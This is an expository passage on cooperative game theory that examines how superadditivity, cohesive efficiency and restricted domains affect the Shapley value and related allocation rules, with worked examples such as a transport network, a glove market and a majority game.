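The glove game is hyperadditive, and player 1 takes 1 whenever he leaves, so the rule gives (1, 0, 0). The majority game is not hyperadditive. If player 3 leaves first, he takes v(123) − v(12) = 0, and players 1 and 2 can then each use him without giving him anything more. Each then has a worth of 1 alone, but together they also have a worth of only 1. All convex games are hyperadditive, and on them Bahel's rule coincides with the Shapley value. On the larger class of hyperadditive games, the core guarantee holds, but the average marginal value is not additive.

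### What two players gain from a link

Superadditivity also supports a guarantee about forming links between players. In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), Roger Myerson considered players who can cooperate only through a network of links between pairs. He looked for a rule that assigns payoffs to every possible network so that each connected group divides exactly its own worth, and adding a link changes the payoffs of the two players it joins by the same amount.

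Only one rule satisfies both conditions. It replaces the worth of each coalition with the total worth of its connected parts, then takes the Shapley value of the resulting game. If every pair of players is linked, every coalition is connected, so the rule gives the ordinary Shapley value. Myerson proved that if the original game is superadditive, a new link never lowers the payoff of either player who forms it.

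Haeringer (2002), in *On the Stability of Cooperation Structures*, gives a calculation that shows why. A link between i and j matters only to groups that would fall apart without it. Suppose removing the link would split such a group C into C_i, which contains i, and C_j, which contains j. The link then changes what C's members earn by

v(C) − v(C_i) − v(C_j).

The gain to each of the two players is a sum of these differences with positive weights. Superadditivity makes every difference non-negative.

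Without superadditivity, a link can hurt both players who form it. Suppose the transport network's owners have links 1–2 and 2–3 only. Players 1 and 3 cannot coordinate without player 2, so as a coalition they earn their separate worths, 3 + 2 = 5. Myerson's rule gives (3, 1, 2). If players 1 and 3 now form a link, their coalition is connected and earns only 3. This drop of 2 has a weight of 1/6 in each of their payoffs, so each loses ⅓. Player 2 gains ⅔, and the payoffs become the Shapley value, (8/3, 5/3, 5/3).

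Myerson's guarantee covers only the two players who form the link. In the majority game, which is superadditive, the links 1–2 and 2–3 lead to payoffs of (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Adding the link 1–3 raises the payoffs of players 1 and 3 to 1/3 each but halves player 2's payoff to 1/3, because the others no longer need him as an intermediary.

The result also gives another proof that the Shapley value is individually rational on superadditive games. If all possible links are present and player i cuts his own one at a time, no cut raises his payoff. After the last cut he is alone and gets v({i}), so his payoff with all links, which is his Shapley value, is at least v({i}).

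*Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (Myerson, 1980) extends the theorem to meetings of more than two players and to games without freely transferable payoffs. The proof supposes that some meeting hurts one of its members and takes the smallest set of meetings in which this happens. Under Myerson's rule, what player i loses if j withdraws from all meetings equals what j loses if i withdraws, so the harmful meeting must hurt everyone in the connected group. But if the game is superadditive, the group could still have given all its members the payoffs they had without that meeting. This is a contradiction, because Myerson's rule never chooses an outcome when everyone in a connected group could do better.

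Superadditivity is sufficient for these results, but particular networks can hold together without it. Haeringer asks when no player would want to cut any of his links in the network that joins every pair. The condition is that, for every player i and every coalition S containing him,

Σ_{T⊆S, i∈T} [ (|T| − 1)! (n − |T|)! / n! ] · [ v(T) − v(T∖{i}) − v({i}) ] ≥ 0.

Here S consists of player i and the partners he might drop. When S = N, the condition is that his Shapley value is at least his own worth. When S = {i, j}, the pair must earn at least as much together as its members do separately. Larger coalitions may violate superadditivity as long as gains elsewhere in the sum offset the losses.

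In Haeringer's example, single players earn 0, pairs earn 180, groups of three earn 168 and all four players earn 144. With every link in place, each player gets 36. A player who cuts one link gets 21, one who cuts two gets 7, and one who cuts all three gets nothing, so the network is stable. Yet if the players formed two separate pairs, each would get 90. They would not then link the pairs, because the two players who formed the link would lose 41 each. Haeringer shows that players who start with no links can also reach the full network, and so get only 36 each, by adding one link at a time, with each new link benefiting the two who form it.

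## What should be divided when splitting up earns more?

In the transport network, the three owners earn 6 as one group but could earn 7 by splitting up. Ordinary efficiency requires the payoffs to add up to v(N) = 6, so nobody receives the extra 1. Béal and colleagues propose a different axiom for such games. Cohesive efficiency requires the payoffs to add up to the largest total worth of any partition P of the players:

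Σ_i f_i(v) = max_P Σ_{T∈P} v(T).

We write v̄(N) for this maximum. In cohesive games, and therefore in all superadditive ones, v̄(N) = v(N) and the two axioms require the same thing. The term "efficiency" is therefore unambiguous when only superadditive games are considered, but an author who admits all games has to choose between the two axioms.

Most authors choose v(N). Aslan, Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Non-cohesive TU-games*, criticise this choice because it ignores which coalitions form. Trockel and Duman (2025), in *TU-Games*, also revise the dual of a game. The usual dual gives a coalition S the amount v(N) − v(N∖S), by which the total falls if S leaves. In the transport network, this formula gives a fall of 6 − 4 = 2 when player 1 leaves, but the fall would be 7 − 4 = 3 if the players had organised themselves well. Trockel and Duman's dual agrees with the usual one on superadditive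 games.

Cohesive efficiency suits some applications better than others. Béal and colleagues imagine an impartial planner who considers the best way of organising the players when dividing the proceeds. This assumes that the players can split up and that separate groups can pay one another. Neither is possible for the smoke detectors in a prediction model, and cohesive efficiency would make their payoffs add up to 1, twice the ½ that the modeller wants to explain.

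When the players can reorganise, replacing efficiency with cohesive efficiency removes the conflict with individual rationality on all games. The players' own worths may add up to more than v(N), but never to more than v̄(N), because v̄(N) is the maximum total worth over all partitions, including the one that leaves every player alone. However, cohesive efficiency conflicts with two other axioms that the Shapley value satisfies on all games.

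### The conflict with additivity

Béal and colleagues prove that with at least two players, no rule on the unrestricted domain satisfies both cohesive efficiency and additivity. The unanimity game u_12 and its negative are enough to show this.

1. In u_12, players 1 and 2 earn 1 together, so the payoffs must add up to 1.
2. In −u_12, players 1 and 2 lose 1 if they are in the same coalition. The best partitions separate them, so the payoffs must add up to 0.
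3. The sum of the two games is the game in which every coalition earns 0, so its payoffs must also add up to 0.
4. Additivity requires the totals in the first two games to add up to the total in the third, but 1 + 0 is not 0.

The original proof uses any strictly superadditive game in which single players earn 0, together with the negative of that game.

For a fixed partition, the total worth of its parts in v + w is the sum of their total worths in v and in w. The best total in v + w, however, equals the sum of the best totals in v and in w only if some partition is best for both games. No partition is best for both u_12 and −u_12, since players 1 and 2 are together in every best partition for u_12 and apart in every best partition for −u_12. If v and w are cohesive, the grand coalition is a best partition for both, so the best totals add up. The Shapley value satisfies both axioms on the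 cohesive domain, and hence on the superadditive one.

### The conflict with strong monotonicity

Under Young's axiom of strong monotonicity, a player's payoff is no lower in one game than in another if none of his marginal contributions is lower. His payoff therefore stays the same if his marginal contributions do. Béal and colleagues show that with three or more players, no allocation rule defined on all games satisfies both this axiom and cohesive efficiency.

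1. In u_12 − u_123, players 1 and 2 earn 1 as a pair, but all three players together earn 0. The best total is 1.
2. Adding u_23 gives u_12 + u_23 − u_123, where the best total is still 1. The addition lowers nobody's marginal contributions, so nobody's payoff falls. Since the total has not changed, nobody's payoff rises either.
3. We can reach the same game by starting from u_23 − u_123 and adding u_12, so u_12 − u_123 and u_23 − u_123 must have the same payoffs. By the same argument, u_13 − u_123 has these payoffs too. Call them x. They add up to 1.
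4. Now remove u_12 from u_12 − u_123, which leaves −u_123. Player 3's marginal contributions do not change, so he gets x_3 in −u_123. Removing u_13 from u_13 − u_123 shows that player 2 gets x_2, and removing u_23 from u_23 − u_123 shows that player 1 gets x_1. Any further players are null in all these games, so their payoffs do not change either.
5. The payoffs in −u_123 therefore add up to 1. But the best total in that game is 0, which the players reach by not all joining the same coalition.

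The 2019 working paper prints u_N instead of u_123. These are the same game with three players, but with four or more, the coalition {1,2,3} would earn 2 in u_12 + u_23 − u_N, and the total would change in step 2. Using u_123 makes the proof work for three or more players.

With two players the axioms are compatible. Béal and colleagues give the rule that assigns each player the larger of his own worth and his Shapley value. Both players get their Shapley values, which add up to v(12), if cooperation yields a surplus, and their own worths if it yields a loss.

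Only one game in the proof, u_12 + u_23 − u_123, is superadditive. In the others, some players would do better to separate. The contradiction therefore cannot arise on the superadditive domain, where the Shapley value satisfies both axioms. The Shapley value is strongly monotonic because each player's payoff is an average of that player's own marginal contributions.

### Two modified Shapley values

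One way to obtain a cohesively efficient rule is to correct the worths before applying the Shapley value. The superadditive cover of v, written v̄, gives each coalition S the total worth of its best partition:

v̄(S) = max over partitions P of S of Σ_{T∈P} v(T).

The cover is superadditive because a best partition of S and a best partition of a disjoint coalition T together form a partition of S ∪ T. It is the smallest superadditive game in which every coalition is worth at least as much as in v, so v̄ = v if v is already superadditive. Béal and colleagues call the Shapley value of the cover the superadditive Shapley value.

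In the transport network, the cover changes two worths. The pair 13 now earns 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 3, because its members can use their routes separately, and the grand coalition earns 7 instead of 6. The dividends of the cover are 3 for player 1, 0 for player 2, 2 for player 3, 2 for the pair 12, 0 for the pair 13, 2 for the pair 23 and −2 for the grand coalition. Dividing each dividend equally among the members of its coalition gives

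- player 1: 3 + 1 − ⅔ = 10/3
- player 2: 1 + 1 − ⅔ = 4/3
- player 3: 2 + 1 − ⅔ = 7/3

The other way is to calculate the Shapley value from the original worths and then give every player an equal share of the missing surplus:

Sh_i(v) + [ v̄(N) − v(N) ] / n.

The working paper calls this the efficient egalitarian Shapley value. The version that Béal and colleagues published in 2021 calls it the cohesive Shapley value, according to *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* (Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada, 2025), and we use that shorter name. In the transport network, the Shapley value is (8/3, 5/3, 5/3) and the missing surplus is 1, so adding 1/3 to each payoff gives (3, 2, 2). No other cohesively efficient rule is closer to the Shapley value in Euclidean distance, because dividing a given surplus equally minimizes the sum of the squared changes.

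The cohesive Shapley value is also the Shapley value of a game in which we raise only the worth of the grand coalition to v̄(N). This explains why player 2 gets 2 under this rule but 4/3 under the superadditive Shapley value. Suppose player 2 arrives last. Under the cohesive Shapley value, the worth of players 1 and 3 together is still 3, so player 2 adds 7 − 3 = 4. Under the superadditive Shapley value, their worth is raised to the 5 they could earn by working separately, so player 2 adds 7 − 5 = 2.

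The same feature can reward a player who contributes nothing. Take the three-player game −u_12, and suppose that players 1 and 2 are neighbours who would quarrel and lose 1 in total if they worked together. Player 3 is null. The neighbours can avoid the loss by staying apart, so the cover gives every coalition 0 and the superadditive Shapley value gives every player 0. The Shapley value is (−½, −½, 0), and the cohesive Shapley value adds ⅓ to each payoff, which gives (−1/6, −1/6, ⅓). The neighbours therefore each give 1/6 to player 3, although he did nothing to prevent the quarrel.

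The two rules agree when the grand coalition is the only one that can gain by splitting up. This happens in the production example, where the pairs 12, 13 and 23 save 1.4, 1.1 and 0.2, but all three agents together save only 0.7. The best partition, in which agent 3 produces alone, saves 1.4. Both rules give agents 1, 2 and 3 savings of about 0.82, 0.37 and 0.22.

Funaki and colleagues extend the equal top-up to other rules. Starting from any base rule f, they add an equal share of the missing surplus, v̄(N) − Σ_k f_k(v), to each player's payoff. They characterise this procedure by conditions on how to turn base rules into cohesively efficient ones. If the base rule always gives two players the same payoff, they must still receive the same afterwards. If two base rules give a player the same payoff and have the same total in some game, his final payoff in that game must be the same under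 both. Finally, for a given base rule, if a player's base payoff and the missing surplus are the same in two games, his final payoff must be the same in both.

If the last condition instead compares games with the same ratio of v̄(N) to the base total, the result is a proportional top-up, which multiplies all base payoffs by that ratio. Funaki and colleagues restrict this version to base rules with positive totals. In the transport network, multiplying the Shapley value by 7/6 gives about (3.11, 1.94, 1.94). Null players still get nothing under this rule, but player 3 gets less than the 2 he could earn alone. Multiplying what each player can earn alone by 7/5 gives (4.2, 0, 2.8), which leaves nothing for player 2, although the total would be only 5 without his junction.

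### What each rule keeps

The superadditive Shapley value satisfies the null player axiom on all games. If adding player i never changes the worth of a coalition, he earns 0 alone and adds nothing to any part of a partition, so he is also null in the cover. It is also individually rational on all games, because the cover is superadditive and leaves single players' worths unchanged. The neighbours' game shows that the cohesive Shapley value satisfies neither axiom on the unrestricted domain.

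The cohesive Shapley value does better on additivity. It equals the ordinary Shapley value on every cohesive game, so it is additive on those games. The superadditive Shapley value equals the ordinary one on every superadditive game, but it is not always additive on cohesive games. Let v be the earlier game in which player 3 is the coordinator. The superadditive Shapley value is (1, 1, 0) in v and (½, ½, 0) in u_12, which add up to (3/2, 3/2, 0). In v + u_12, players 1 and 2 earn 2 as a pair and all three players earn 3. This game is superadditive, so its superadditive Shapley value is the ordinary one, (4/3, 4/3, ⅓), which differs from that sum.

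Béal and colleagues characterise each rule by requiring additivity only where it causes no conflict, then adding an axiom that extends the result to the remaining games. For the superadditive Shapley value, the axioms are cohesive efficiency, equal treatment, the null player axiom and two others:

- Active additivity requires additivity only if, in both games, no coalition can earn more by splitting up. These are exactly the superadditive games.
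- Invariance to inactive coalitions requires the payoffs to depend only on coalitions that earn strictly more than any partition of their members into smaller groups.

A game and its cover have the same coalitions of this second kind, with the same worths, so the invariance axiom requires the same payoffs in both. This reduces the problem to superadditive games, where the other axioms are Shapley's and only the Shapley value satisfies them. The superadditive Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies both cohesive efficiency and balanced contributions. Balanced contributions is Myerson's condition that player i loses as much if j leaves as j loses if i leaves.

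The characterisation of the cohesive Shapley value also uses cohesive efficiency and equal treatment, but it requires the null player axiom and additivity only on cohesive games. Its invariance axiom covers only changes to v(N), the worth of the grand coalition. If v(N) equals the total worth of the best way of splitting up, lowering v(N) must not change the payoffs. In the transport network, raising v(N) from 6 to 7 makes the game cohesive, and by the axiom the payoffs stay the same when v(N) is lowered back to 6.

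This requirement is weaker than invariance to inactive coalitions, which also lets one change the worths of smaller coalitions. Béal and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger axiom may seem too demanding because it can equate very different games. In the coordinator game, for example, it allows us to raise the worth of the pair 12 from 1 to 2. This makes sense if players 1 and 2 can stay apart and transfer money to each other, but not if the pair's low worth reflects an obstacle to doing so.

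Equal surplus division uses only the worths of single players and the grand coalition, so the only change needed is to replace v(N) with v̄(N). Each player then gets his own worth plus an equal share of v̄(N) − Σ_j v({j}). In the transport network this is (11/3, ⅔, 8/3). Béal and colleagues characterise this rule by replacing the null player axiom in the list for the cohesive Shapley value with individual rationality on all games. They call it the efficient egalitarian equal surplus division, and it appears in the last row of the table.

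| Rule | Total payoff | Additive on | Null players get 0 on | Individually rational on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | v(N) | all games | all games | superadditive games |
| Superadditive Shapley value | v̄(N) | superadditive games | all games | all games |
| Cohesive Shapley value | v̄(N) | cohesive games | cohesive games | superadditive games |
| Equal surplus division with v̄(N) | v̄(N) | cohesive games | neither class | all games |

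Bargaining can also lead to the superadditive Shapley value. In *Bidding for the surplus*, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2001) designed a game in which players bid and then make proposals. If the underlying coalitional game is zero-monotonic, the equilibrium payoffs are its Shapley value. In a modified version that works for all coalitional games, the players form a best partition and receive the Shapley value of the superadditive cover. Under these rules, self-interested players can therefore reach the outcome that Béal and colleagues assign to a planner.

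The payoffs may be difficult to calculate, because the superadditive Shapley value requires a best partition of every coalition and the cohesive Shapley value requires one of the grand coalition. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) identifies a class of games where finding a best partition is much easier, because an algorithm can find one for any given coalition in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of players. These games satisfy the convexity inequality for every two overlapping coalitions, but not necessarily for disjoint ones. For example, suppose every group that registers separately receives a grant of 1, whatever its size. Two groups lose a grant by merging, so in the best partition each player registers alone. For games in this class, the cover is convex, so the superadditive Shapley value lies in the core of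 the cover.

### Fixing the partition first

Aumann and Drèze take the partition as given instead of choosing the best one, and they adapt Shapley's axioms to it. The payoffs within each part must add up to that part's worth, so no money passes between parts. Symmetry applies only to relabellings that keep every player in his own part. Additivity and the null player axiom remain unchanged.

Exactly one rule satisfies these axioms on the unrestricted domain. It calculates the Shapley value separately within each part, ignoring coalitions that include members of other parts. To prove this, Aumann and Drèze consider a multiple αu_T of a unanimity game. Players outside T are null and get 0. If T lies within one part, its members share α equally. If T spans several parts, every part is worth 0, so by symmetry each member of T gets 0. Additivity then determines the payoffs in all other games.

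Additivity holds here because the partition does not change with the game. The total to be divided is the sum of the parts' worths, so when two games are added, their totals add too. The rule can still violate individual rationality if the game within a part is not superadditive. For instance, if the only part is the grand coalition, the rule is the Shapley value, which can give a player less than they would earn alone when the game is not superadditive.

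For the transport network, we would presumably choose a partition that earns 7, but two partitions do. In one, player 1 works alone and players 2 and 3 form a pair, which gives (3, 1, 3). In the other, players 1 and 2 form a pair and player 3 works alone, which gives (4, 1, 2). The choice therefore moves one unit between players 1 and 3. Béal and colleagues object that the game gives no basis for choosing between the two partitions.

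Breaking the tie does not solve the problem. If the pair 12 earned 5.01 instead of 5, the partition containing it would be the only best one, and the payoffs would be (4.005, 1.005, 2). If the pair 12 still earned 5 but the pair 23 earned 4.01 instead of 4, the payoffs would be (3, 1.005, 3.005). Changing one worth by a hundredth can therefore lower player 3's payoff by about one unit. The two modified Shapley values avoid such jumps because v̄(N) changes only slightly when the worths change slightly.

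The core does not depend on which best partition we choose. For a given partition, Aumann and Drèze define the core as the set of divisions in which each part divides its own worth and no coalition can earn more than its members receive. They prove that if this core is not empty, it equals the core of the superadditive cover. In the transport network, both partitions lead to the single division (3, 2, 2). Player 2, the junction, can add 2 to what either player 1 or player 3 earns alone, but can work with only one of them. Competition between those two gives player 2 the whole 2. The cohesive Shapley value agrees with the core here, but lies outside it in the neighbours' game. The superadditive Shapley value lies outside the core in the transport network, because it gives players 2 and 3 a total of 11/3, less than the 4 they can earn as a pair.

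Unlike the core, Aumann and Drèze's rule does not account for what players could earn with members of other parts. The production example has only one best partition, for which the rule gives agents 1 and 2 savings of 0.7 each and agent 3 nothing. But agent 1 could save 1.1 with agent 3, while agent 2 could save only 0.2 with agent 3, so agent 1 has the stronger case for a larger share. Both modified Shapley values reflect this difference and give agent 1 more than twice as much as agent 2.

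The modified Shapley values also give agent 3 about 0.22, although he produces alone and saves nothing. Agents 1 and 2 would have to pay him this amount from their savings. If antitrust law or the cost of transfers rules out such payments, the modified Shapley values are not feasible, but Aumann and Drèze's rule still is.

The players may not form the best partition. Aumann and Drèze point out that the poor communication behind many failures of superadditivity can also prevent this. If the transport owners work separately, they earn only 5. A rule that divides 7 among them can then be carried out only if someone organises them better or supplies the missing 2.

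## Do Shapley's original axioms still single out one rule?

Shapley proved his uniqueness theorem for superadditive games, and Dubey later proved it for all games, with payoffs that add up to v(N). Both versions single out the same rule, but the proof for superadditive games needs an extra step.

Shapley's own list has only three axioms, which are additivity, symmetry and a single axiom that combines efficiency with the null player axiom. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives the combined form. If outsiders never add anything to a coalition T or to any part of it, so that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, then the members of T must receive v(T) in total. Setting T = N gives efficiency. If player i is null, the condition holds for N and for N without i, which have the same worth, so i must get nothing. Symmetry requires that relabelling the players relabels their payoffs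 in the same way. It implies equal treatment, because swapping two players who contribute the same leaves the game unchanged.

### The proof on each domain

Suppose a rule satisfies efficiency, equal treatment, additivity and the null player axiom on all games. Let d_T be the dividend of coalition T in a game v.

1. In the game d_T·u_T, the players outside T are null, so they get 0.
2. The members of T all contribute the same, so they get equal payoffs.
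3. The payoffs add up to d_T, so each member of T gets d_T/|T|.
4. The game v is the sum of the games d_T·u_T. By additivity, player i gets the sum of d_T/|T| over all coalitions T that contain him.

This determines every payoff, so at most one rule satisfies the axioms. The Shapley value satisfies them, so it is the only one.

On the superadditive domain, the proof fails if a coalition T of two or more players has a negative dividend, because d_T·u_T is then not superadditive and the axioms do not cover it. The remedy is to move the negative terms to the other side, as we did earlier for the majority game:

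v + Σ_{d_T<0} |d_T|·u_T = Σ_{d_T>0} d_T·u_T.

Every game in this equation is superadditive, and so is every sum of them. Steps 1 to 3 give the payoffs in all the unanimity terms, so additivity leaves only one possibility for the payoffs in v.

For the majority game, the equation is v + 2u_123 = u_12 + u_13 + u_23. Player 1 gets 2/3 in 2u_123, 1/2 in each of u_12 and u_13, and 0 in u_23. His payoff in v plus 2/3 therefore equals 1/2 + 1/2, so he gets 1/3 in v. The same calculation gives the other two players 1/3 each.

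Equal treatment and efficiency would have been enough here, since all three players are interchangeable, but they are not enough in the three-trader glove market, where player 1 owns the only left glove. There, v + u_123 = u_12 + u_13. Player 1's payoff plus 1/3 equals 1, so he gets 2/3. Player 2's payoff plus 1/3 equals 1/2, so he gets 1/6, and so does player 3.

The proof uses only two facts about the superadditive domain: it contains all positive multiples of unanimity games, and the sum of any two superadditive games is also superadditive. Safokem (2023), in *On Axioms and Validity Domains in Game Theory*, credits Peleg and Sudhölter with a general theorem of this kind, which also covers the convex, zero-monotonic, cohesive and monotone games.

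### Extending a rule to all games

We can also derive the superadditive theorem from the theorem for all games, which shows more clearly what a domain needs. Let f be an additive rule on the superadditive domain. Any game v is a difference P − Q of two superadditive games. For example, P can collect the terms with positive dividends, and Q the terms with negative dividends, with their signs reversed. Define a new rule on all games by

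F(v) = f(P) − f(Q).

The result does not depend on which difference we choose. If P − Q = P′ − Q′, then P + Q′ = P′ + Q, and additivity gives f(P) + f(Q′) = f(P′) + f(Q). *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games* (Housman, 2001) uses the same construction.

The new rule F is efficient and additive because f is. For F to also satisfy the null player axiom, every game with a null player must be a difference of two superadditive games in which that player is also null. This holds because every coalition containing a null player has dividend 0, so the player appears in none of the terms of P or Q. Similarly, if players i and j contribute the same to every coalition, then S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j} have equal dividends whenever S contains neither player. The two players are therefore interchangeable in both P and Q, so F treats them equally.

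F thus satisfies all four axioms on all games, so it is the Shapley value. Since F agrees with f on superadditive games, f is the Shapley value there. One can test other axioms in the same way, including those about nullifying players, whose presence makes any coalition worth zero.

Suppose each of two players earns 1 alone and the pair also earns 1. Written as a list (v(1), v(2), v(12)), this game is (1, 1, 1), which is not superadditive but equals (1, 1, 2) − (0, 0, 1). The axioms give payoffs of (1, 1) in (1, 1, 2) and (½, ½) in (0, 0, 1), so the extended rule gives their difference, (½, ½), in (1, 1, 1).

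On a domain that is too small, the axioms may not single out one rule. Suppose the domain contains only the positive multiples of v = (10, 0, 12). Neither player is null and the two are not interchangeable, so any fixed proportional split of v(12) satisfies the axioms. Now add the game w = (10, 0, 10), in which player 2 is null, and all sums of positive multiples of v and w. The axioms then require payoffs of (10, 0) in w, but they still do not determine the split in v.

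If we can also subtract games, the domain includes v − w = (0, 0, 2), in which the players are interchangeable and get 1 each. By additivity, their payoffs in v are then (10, 0) + (1, 1) = (11, 1). Without subtraction, we cannot make this argument, because (0, 0, 2) is not a difference of two games in the domain whose players are interchangeable.

The game w is the subgame of v that counts only player 1's contribution, giving each coalition S the worth v(S ∩ {1}). Neyman proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) that, for any game, the axioms single out the Shapley value on the set of games formed by adding and subtracting that game and its subgames. A domain can therefore be much smaller than the superadditive one and still determine the rule, provided it contains the right games.

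### Games without null players

If player i joins a non-empty coalition S in a strictly superadditive game, then v(S ∪ {i}) is greater than v(S) + v({i}). A null player has v({i}) = 0 and adds nothing to S, so the inequality would fail. With two or more players, no strictly superadditive game has a null player, so the null player axiom excludes no rules. The Shapley value, equal division and equal surplus division all satisfy the four axioms on this domain.

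This can produce odd payoffs. Take the earlier three-player game with v(1) = v(13) = 10 and v(12) = v(123) = 12, in which player 3 is null, and add 0.01·|S|² to the worth of every coalition S. The game becomes strictly superadditive, because |S ∪ T|² exceeds |S|² + |T|² for disjoint non-empty S and T. Player 3 now adds between 0.01 and 0.05 to any coalition he joins. The Shapley value gives him 0.03, equal surplus division about 0.70 and equal division 4.03. The four axioms rule out none of these payoffs.

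Housman describes how many rules remain when a rule is also linear, meaning that it is additive and that multiplying all worths by a positive number multiplies all payoffs by it. Let A_m(i) be the average worth of the m-player coalitions that contain player i, and B_m(i) the average worth of those that do not. On any domain that is closed under relabelling, addition and positive multiples, the linear, efficient and symmetric rules are exactly those of the form

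f_i(v) = (1/n) · [ v(N) + Σ_{m=1}^{n−1} β_m · (A_m(i) − B_m(i)) ].

We can choose each β_m freely. Setting them all to 0 gives equal division, and setting them all to 1 gives the Shapley value. Setting β_1 to n − 1 and the rest to 0 gives equal surplus division. The null player axiom forces every β_m to be 1 on the unrestricted and superadditive domains, but leaves all choices possible on the strictly superadditive domain.

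The difference argument does not extend the null player axiom from strictly superadditive games to all games. Let w be the game in which every coalition S earns |S|². Adding a large enough multiple of w to any game gives a strictly superadditive game, so every game is still a difference of two games in the domain. All players are interchangeable in w, so adding it preserves equal treatment. But no game in the domain, including w, has a null player, so a player who is null in the original game is not null in either part of the difference.

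Pintér's contrast between monotone and strictly monotone games has the same explanation, since only the monotone domain contains the unanimity games and their null players.

But strictly monotone games can have dummies in Casajus and Huettner's sense, meaning players who always add exactly their own worth. With v(1) = 1, v(2) = 3 and v(12) = 4, both players are dummies, so a rule that gives dummies their own worth must give them 1 and 3, whereas equal division gives them 2 each. Safokem notes that this dummy axiom and the null player axiom are interchangeable on the domain of all games when the other axioms hold. They are not interchangeable on strictly monotone games, where the dummy axiom restores uniqueness. This is because adding a small amount ε per member to a monotone game turns a null player into a dummy with worth ε. He must get ε in both the new game and the added one, which leaves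 him 0 in the original.

Strictly superadditive games have no dummies either, so the dummy axiom does not help, but a stronger axiom would, such as one requiring each player's payoff to lie between his smallest and largest marginal contributions. To see why, take a superadditive game in which player i is null and add ε·|S|² to the worth of every coalition S. Player i's contributions, and therefore his payoff, are then at most (2n − 1)·ε, and the same bound applies to his payoff in the added game. Since ε can be as small as we like, the extended rule must give him 0 in the original game.

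### Games where every worth is 0 or 1

A game is simple if every coalition is worth 0 or 1. Such games describe votes, in which a coalition wins if it can pass a proposal on its own and loses otherwise. Their Shapley value is called the Shapley-Shubik index and is used to measure voting power. Shapley asked in 1953 whether axioms could single out a rule on simple games alone. Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* shows that the answer depends on which simple games the domain includes.

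If it includes all of them, Shapley's axioms are enough. Let e_S be the game in which S wins and every other coalition loses. Any simple game is the sum of the games e_S for its winning coalitions, and all the partial sums are simple too. We can find the payoffs in these games by working down from the grand coalition. With three players:

- e_123 is the same as u_123, so the payoffs are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).
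- Since u_12 = e_12 + e_123, the payoffs in e_12 are (½, ½, 0) − (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) = (1/6, 1/6, −⅓).
- In the same way, the payoffs in e_13 are (1/6, −⅓, 1/6).

The glove market is also a simple game, with winning coalitions 12, 13 and 123. Adding the three payoff lists gives its Shapley value, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

In e_12, players 1 and 2 win as a pair but lose if player 3 joins them. This makes little sense in a vote, where more support should not defeat a proposal, so theorists usually admit only monotone simple games in which the grand coalition wins. But the grand coalition earns 2 in the sum of any two such games, so the sum is not a simple game and additivity never applies. Safokem gives an example of another rule that satisfies all four axioms on this domain, which divides 1 equally among the players who are not null. In the glove market, this rule gives each player ⅓, although player 1 belongs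 to every winning coalition.

The same problem arises on the domain of superadditive simple games, which are all monotone and in which no two disjoint coalitions can both win. Shapley's theorem holds on the domain of all superadditive games but fails if we keep only those whose worths are 0 or 1, because adding two of these games gives a game outside the domain.

Dubey restored uniqueness on both domains by replacing additivity with an axiom now called transfer. For two simple games v and w, let v ∨ w be the game in which a coalition wins if it wins in v or in w, and let v ∧ w be the game in which it wins only if it wins in both. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) states the axiom as

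f(v) + f(w) = f(v ∨ w) + f(v ∧ w).

Each coalition has the same total number of wins on both sides of the transfer equation, since v + w = (v ∨ w) + (v ∧ w). An additive rule on all games therefore satisfies transfer, but transfer does not require v + w to be in the domain. On superadditive simple games, transfer applies only if v ∨ w is superadditive. The game u_12 ∨ u_34 is not superadditive, because the disjoint coalitions {1,2} and {3,4} both win.

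The proof builds a game from its minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any member left. In the glove market these are 12 and 13, so the game is u_12 ∨ u_13. A coalition that wins in both parts must contain all three players, so u_12 ∧ u_13 = u_123. Transfer gives

(½, ½, 0) + (½, 0, ½) − (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

Equal division among the non-null players violates transfer because it gives everyone ⅓ in both u_12 ∨ u_13 and u_123. If a game has more minimal winning coalitions, we add them one at a time, each time expressing the game through games with fewer minimal winning coalitions. Every coalition that wins in one of these games also wins in the original, so they are superadditive if the original is.

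Transfer implies that if a minimal winning coalition other than N becomes losing and nothing else changes, each player's payoff changes by an amount that depends only on that coalition. If the pair 12 stops winning, players 1 and 2 each lose 1/6 and player 3 gains 1/3, whether the game was the majority game or the glove market. *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* gives a characterisation for superadditive simple games, with a clearer restatement of transfer and a weaker alternative to it.

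Later work weakened other parts of the theorem. Feltkamp's *Alternative Axiomatic Characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf Values* (1995) extended Dubey's characterisation to all simple games and to all coalitional games, so additivity is stronger than necessary even where it applies. Einy and Haimanko's *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* replaced efficiency on simple games with the requirement that if one player gains power, someone else must lose some. Their axioms include the dummy axiom, which already gives a player 1 if he alone decides every vote.

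### Games with unknown worths

Finding the worth of every coalition may be too expensive. When companies share the cost of a joint project, each worth may require its own engineering study, and each additional company roughly doubles the number of coalitions. Housman therefore studies games in which we know the worths only of coalitions of certain sizes, always including the grand coalition. The rule has to divide v(N) using only these worths.

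The domain then also determines which complete games are consistent with the known worths, and Housman calls a player null only if the player is null in all of them. On the unrestricted domain, if the worths of coalitions of some sizes are unknown, no player is null in this sense, because the unknown worths could always be such that the player contributes something. The null player axiom therefore excludes no rules. Every rule in Housman's family satisfies the axioms, and the family has one free number β_m for each known coalition size below n.

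Superadditivity limits the unknown worths, sometimes tightly enough to identify null players. Suppose three players have the worths v(1) = 1, v(2) = v(3) = 0 and v(123) = 1, and the worths of the pairs are unknown. If the game is superadditive, the pair 12 earns at least v(1) + v(2) = 1 and at most v(123) − v(3) = 1, so it earns 1. By the same reasoning, the pair 13 earns 1 and the pair 23 earns 0. Players 2 and 3 are therefore null, and player 1 must get everything. Within Housman's family, this is possible only if β_1 = 2, which gives equal surplus division. So when only the individual worths and v(N) are known, the axioms that usually single out the Shapley value single out equal surplus division instead.

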